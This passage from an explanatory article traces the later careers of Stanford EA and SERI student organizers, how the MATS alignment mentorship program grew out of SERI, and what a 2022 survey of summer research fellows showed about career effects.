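Graduation is predictable, and a master's degree can delay a student leader's departure. Jeyapragasan led Stanford EA while studying for a master's. Mukobi finished a bachelor's degree in June 2023, a year after SAIA began, and stayed at Stanford for a master's. Both groups got more time with an experienced leader, but their next leaders might not make the same choice.

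Losing organizers to jobs is more awkward, because both student groups exist partly to help people find those jobs. Stanford AI Alignment describes its mission as accelerating students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety", and Mukobi's plan included a promise to give core members every possible help in finding such work. The most experienced and best-connected organizers are likely to get the earliest offers. In the illustration, if early departures cut average service from two years to eighteen months, the core at the low end would settle at four or five people instead of six.

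On its current team page, Stanford EA invites applications for an expanding board because earlier leaders "take leave for career opportunities". That could mean leaves of absence from the university or resignations from the board. The page lists no current board members, so it is unclear whether the group is replacing one or two people or nearly everyone.

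## Where did the organizers go afterward?

Public sources document the later work of at least seven people who helped run SERI, Stanford EA or a program that grew out of them. Most stayed in AI safety, and at least three co-founded organizations. This sample is small and probably overrepresents the most successful organizers. SERI had 12 undergraduate affiliates in spring 2021 alone, and it is unclear what most of the students who ran its events did next.

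| Person | Role at SERI or Stanford EA | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Led Stanford EA from mid-2019; SERI's Program Director by mid-2022 | AI safety programs at MIT and Harvard, then work on democracy at Civitech |
| Oliver Zhang | Helped start MATS at SERI in 2021; probably ran much of SERI's 2021 summer program | Co-founder of the Center for AI Safety |
| Ryan Kidd | Did alignment research for SERI; helped lead MATS from April 2022 | Chief executive of MATS |
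| Christian Smith | Helped lead MATS by October 2022, while it was still part of SERI | Chief operating officer of MATS |
| Sage Bergerson | Helped organize SERI's 2022 summer fellowship | Research, with a grant from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund |
| Felipe Calero Forero | Stanford EA member; no known SERI role | AI policy research at GovAI and RAND, both now in the past |
| Gabriel Mukobi | Co-president of Stanford EA and of Stanford AI Alignment; no known SERI post | Master's in computer science at Stanford from 2023 |

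### How MATS grew out of SERI

MATS, then called the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, began as a SERI project in autumn 2021. It pairs newcomers to AI alignment with experienced researchers. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, a forum post from that December, describes a six-week trial in which one researcher, Hubinger, mentored everyone. For the final test, each participant chose a piece of alignment research from Hubinger's list, then explained and expanded on it. SERI planned to publish the 10 to 15 results and invite comments, and Hubinger would decide who went on to original research. The organizers also offered to write a guide for "other prospective community builders" on how they had created MATS, so they apparently saw creating it as the same kind of work as running a student group.

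An account called ozhang published that post. "Oliver Z" later co-wrote *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022), which invited applications for a second round. Both names almost certainly refer to Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and runs competitions and fellowships to draw more researchers into the field.

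Zhang is probably also the Stanford EA board member who did much of the work on SERI's 2021 summer program. Jeyapragasan gave only that person's first name, Oliver, but Zhang shares the name and helped run another SERI program that autumn.

The second round, with six mentors, was much more ambitious than the trial. Participants would read and discuss alignment research part-time for four weeks, try a project for two, and then, if that went well, spend eight weeks in Berkeley. They could earn $22,000 in total. The organizers thought many capable people were staying out of alignment research because they lacked contacts, peers or financial security. They wanted participants to work one-on-one with mentors and share housing and offices. Stanford EA had recruited its own organizers in a similar way, through small groups, frequent personal conversations and, for some, living together.

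In October, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) announced another round, with 17 mentors, in *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*. They described MATS as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Lightcone Infrastructure and Conjecture. The Long-Term Future Fund paid the stipends because SERI "cannot provide any funding". SERI had supplied the first organizers, the trial and a name that included Stanford, but by its second year MATS depended on other institutions for much of its support.

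MATS now describes itself as independent, but it is unclear when it separated from SERI. An EA Forum job advertisement from 26 May 2023 still used the name "SERI MATS". The formal split probably came after that, though MATS may have kept the old name for a while after separating.

It is also somewhat unclear who founded MATS. MATS calls both Kidd and Smith co-founders, while Stanford EA says that it "incubated" the program. These claims are compatible if the founders include people who built MATS up after the trial. The program's leaders did not all come from the student group. Kidd had done a physics PhD at the University of Queensland in Australia before joining MATS, and did independent alignment research for SERI. Smith had studied particle physics and teaching at Stanford, but it isn't clear whether Smith was ever a member of Stanford EA. The two later co-founded the London Initiative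 for Safe AI.

MATS has become far larger than the program the students started. According to the recruitment notice *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it has supported 446 fellows over four years, about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups. These figures describe MATS participants, very few of whom had organized anything at SERI.

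### Research and policy

Sage Bergerson is the clearest case of an organizer who went into research. Bergerson announced SERI's 2022 summer fellowship, helped write a survey for its fellows, and set aside program time for them to answer it, so it is fairly certain that Bergerson had an organizing role. Bergerson later received a research grant.

Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in computer science in 2023, went into policy. Stanford EA describes Calero Forero as a former researcher at GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, and at RAND, a large American think tank. The work covered AI policy and compute governance, which uses controls on computer chips and data centers to influence how AI develops. Stanford EA doesn't give dates for these jobs or list a current one. It counts Calero Forero among its own alumni, but there is no sign that Calero Forero held a position at SERI.

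Gabriel Mukobi belonged to Stanford EA and to its offshoot for AI safety. SERI probably sponsored that offshoot, but this does not make Mukobi a SERI organizer. In the Washington Post's 2023 report, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, Mukobi hoped to make Stanford a center for AI safety work and said it lagged behind Berkeley. Mukobi entered the master's program that year, and no later step can be dated.

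### From AI safety to democracy

Jeyapragasan first moved on to other universities. As kuhanj on the EA Forum, Jeyapragasan announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety organization in the Boston area, and advertised jobs there. Jeyapragasan was probably one of its founders.

In a later comment, Jeyapragasan, posting as kuhanj, reported spending most of the previous two years on community building at MIT and Harvard, with more emphasis on AI safety than on effective altruism. Jeyapragasan had also advised student groups elsewhere, helped with retreats for their organizers and worked with CEA's events team. The comment is undated, so the work at MIT and Harvard may have begun before the SERI job ended.

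Jeyapragasan now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech, a civic technology company, according to Stanford EA, and is the only one of the seven who has clearly left AI safety. Jeyapragasan has argued that effective altruists too often avoid investigating a problem because many people already work on it, and that US politics is a central example of what they miss. Some readers wanted more specifics, and one objected to private evidence. Jeyapragasan has said that many of the best opportunities cannot be discussed publicly. That may be true, but it makes the case for the change hard for outsiders to judge.

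Jeyapragasan remained involved in effective altruism after the move, and planned to host a session on preserving American democracy at one of the movement's conferences in New York. Jeyapragasan still considers university organizing badly undervalued compared with research.

### Did SERI produce these careers?

SERI can reasonably be credited with helping to create MATS, because its organizers ran the first trial. But this doesn't show that SERI led the people who worked there to their later careers.

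Stanford EA's alumni page provides little evidence about the second claim because it names only Jeyapragasan and Calero Forero. Three more profiles, of a global health leader, a biosecurity researcher and a grantmaker, are unfilled templates that may not describe real people. Even a complete alumni page would probably favor former members with impressive jobs. It would leave out organizers who burned out or took ordinary jobs, and it wouldn't show what any organizer would have done without the group.

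Some organizers were already moving into this work before SERI existed. Jeyapragasan found effective altruism after coming across 80,000 Hours in an online search for high-impact careers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Jeyapragasan recalled feeling intimidated by Stanford EA's meetings and often skipping them because of homework due on Monday. This changed in 2019 with a CEA retreat for organizers, where Jeyapragasan got a place only because another member dropped out. Jeyapragasan learned about CEA's grants at the retreat and was a paid community builder by the time SERI began.

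Mukobi's case is stronger evidence of Stanford EA's influence than of SERI's. Mukobi changed priorities after joining the student group, but the Post's report in the Anchorage Daily News noted that rapid progress in AI was making the group's warnings more believable at the same time. Many people with no connection to Stanford EA also changed their minds about AI in those years.

Jeyapragasan guessed in 2021 that perhaps half of Stanford EA's most committed members would not have become so committed without some outside push. The guess appeared in a post encouraging others to organize, where a higher estimate would have been more persuasive. It is about the student group, and SERI's separate contribution is presumably smaller.

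Organizing can help even someone who was already committed. Jeyapragasan credited it with job opportunities, contacts and skills. kuhanj later wrote that taking university organizing seriously was "upstream of MATS", CEA's Virtual Programs and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. "Upstream" implies that organizing contributed to these projects, but not that nobody else would have started them.

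The same problem arises with the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, said in the *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* notice that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. If so, some credit for Apollo belongs to the SERI organizers who started MATS, but also to Hubinger, the later mentors, BERI and the funders. Adding up everyone's claims would count Apollo several times.

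People who start out in AI safety groups can also end up advancing AI. Jeyapragasan guessed that university AI safety groups contribute about 20 times as much to safety research as to research that makes AI more capable, with a plausible range of 10 to 50 times, but did not really trust the numbers. One reader on the EA Forum expected a less favorable ratio. Another warned that people who begin in safety may switch sides after a few years. An alumni page that counts every job in AI as a success would not separate safety work from work that makes AI more capable.

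### The 2022 survey of summer fellows

The best data on SERI's influence cover participants in its summer program, not the organizers. In 2022, SERI and its counterparts in Switzerland and Cambridge gave their fellows the same questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. L Rudolf L, who had helped design Cambridge's application process but did not run its program day to day, reported the results. The EA Forum's list dates the report to 26 September.

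SERI had 33 fellows that summer, the Swiss program 21 and Cambridge 24. Of these 78 people, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last, but only 20 completed all three. To stay anonymous, fellows made up their own identifying codes, which some could not reproduce later. This left 25 people whose first and last answers could be compared. Fellows who enjoyed the program may have been more willing to keep answering the questionnaires.

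On the most relevant question, fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average began at around 80 percent and did not measurably rise. Swiss fellows started lower and changed their estimates more, in both directions.

The most obvious explanation is that the programs mostly attracted people who had already made up their minds, but the survey could also have missed a real effect. The fellows' starting average of 80 percent left little room to rise. They also first answered after winning a place, so that average already included any boost to their confidence from getting in.

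Fellows' average comfort with taking on a research project of a year or more also barely changed, and a few became much less comfortable. Yet they named learning to do research as one of the main benefits, along with networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. They rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from a similar academic internship. These are self-ratings, and without ratings from mentors it is hard to tell whether fellows improved and became more aware of how difficult research is, or simply wanted to believe that the summer had been useful.

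Fellows who met in person for at least part of the program finished with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favor, compared with four for fully remote fellows. SERI listed 21 of its 33 fellows as remote, though some of them met in person for part of the summer.

When asked what they would have done without the program, fellows most often said they would have taken an internship outside effective altruism and existential risk, done independent research or study, done nothing related to their careers, or taken another job in effective altruism. The programs therefore changed how some fellows spent a summer, though not necessarily their long-term plans.

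A similar program at the University of Chicago had a very different result. It recruited only Chicago students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Its organizer reported that fellows who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as much more important, and that many formed new plans to do such work. The Chicago survey used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a summer program would plausibly change newcomers' plans more than those of people already committed.

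About 325 people applied for SERI's fellowship in 2022, roughly ten for each place. Following up the applicants who narrowly missed out would be a much better test of the fellowship's effect on careers than asking the fellows. A similar test for organizers would be harder, because students usually became organizers by gradually taking on more work, and there was no pool of rejected applicants to compare them with.
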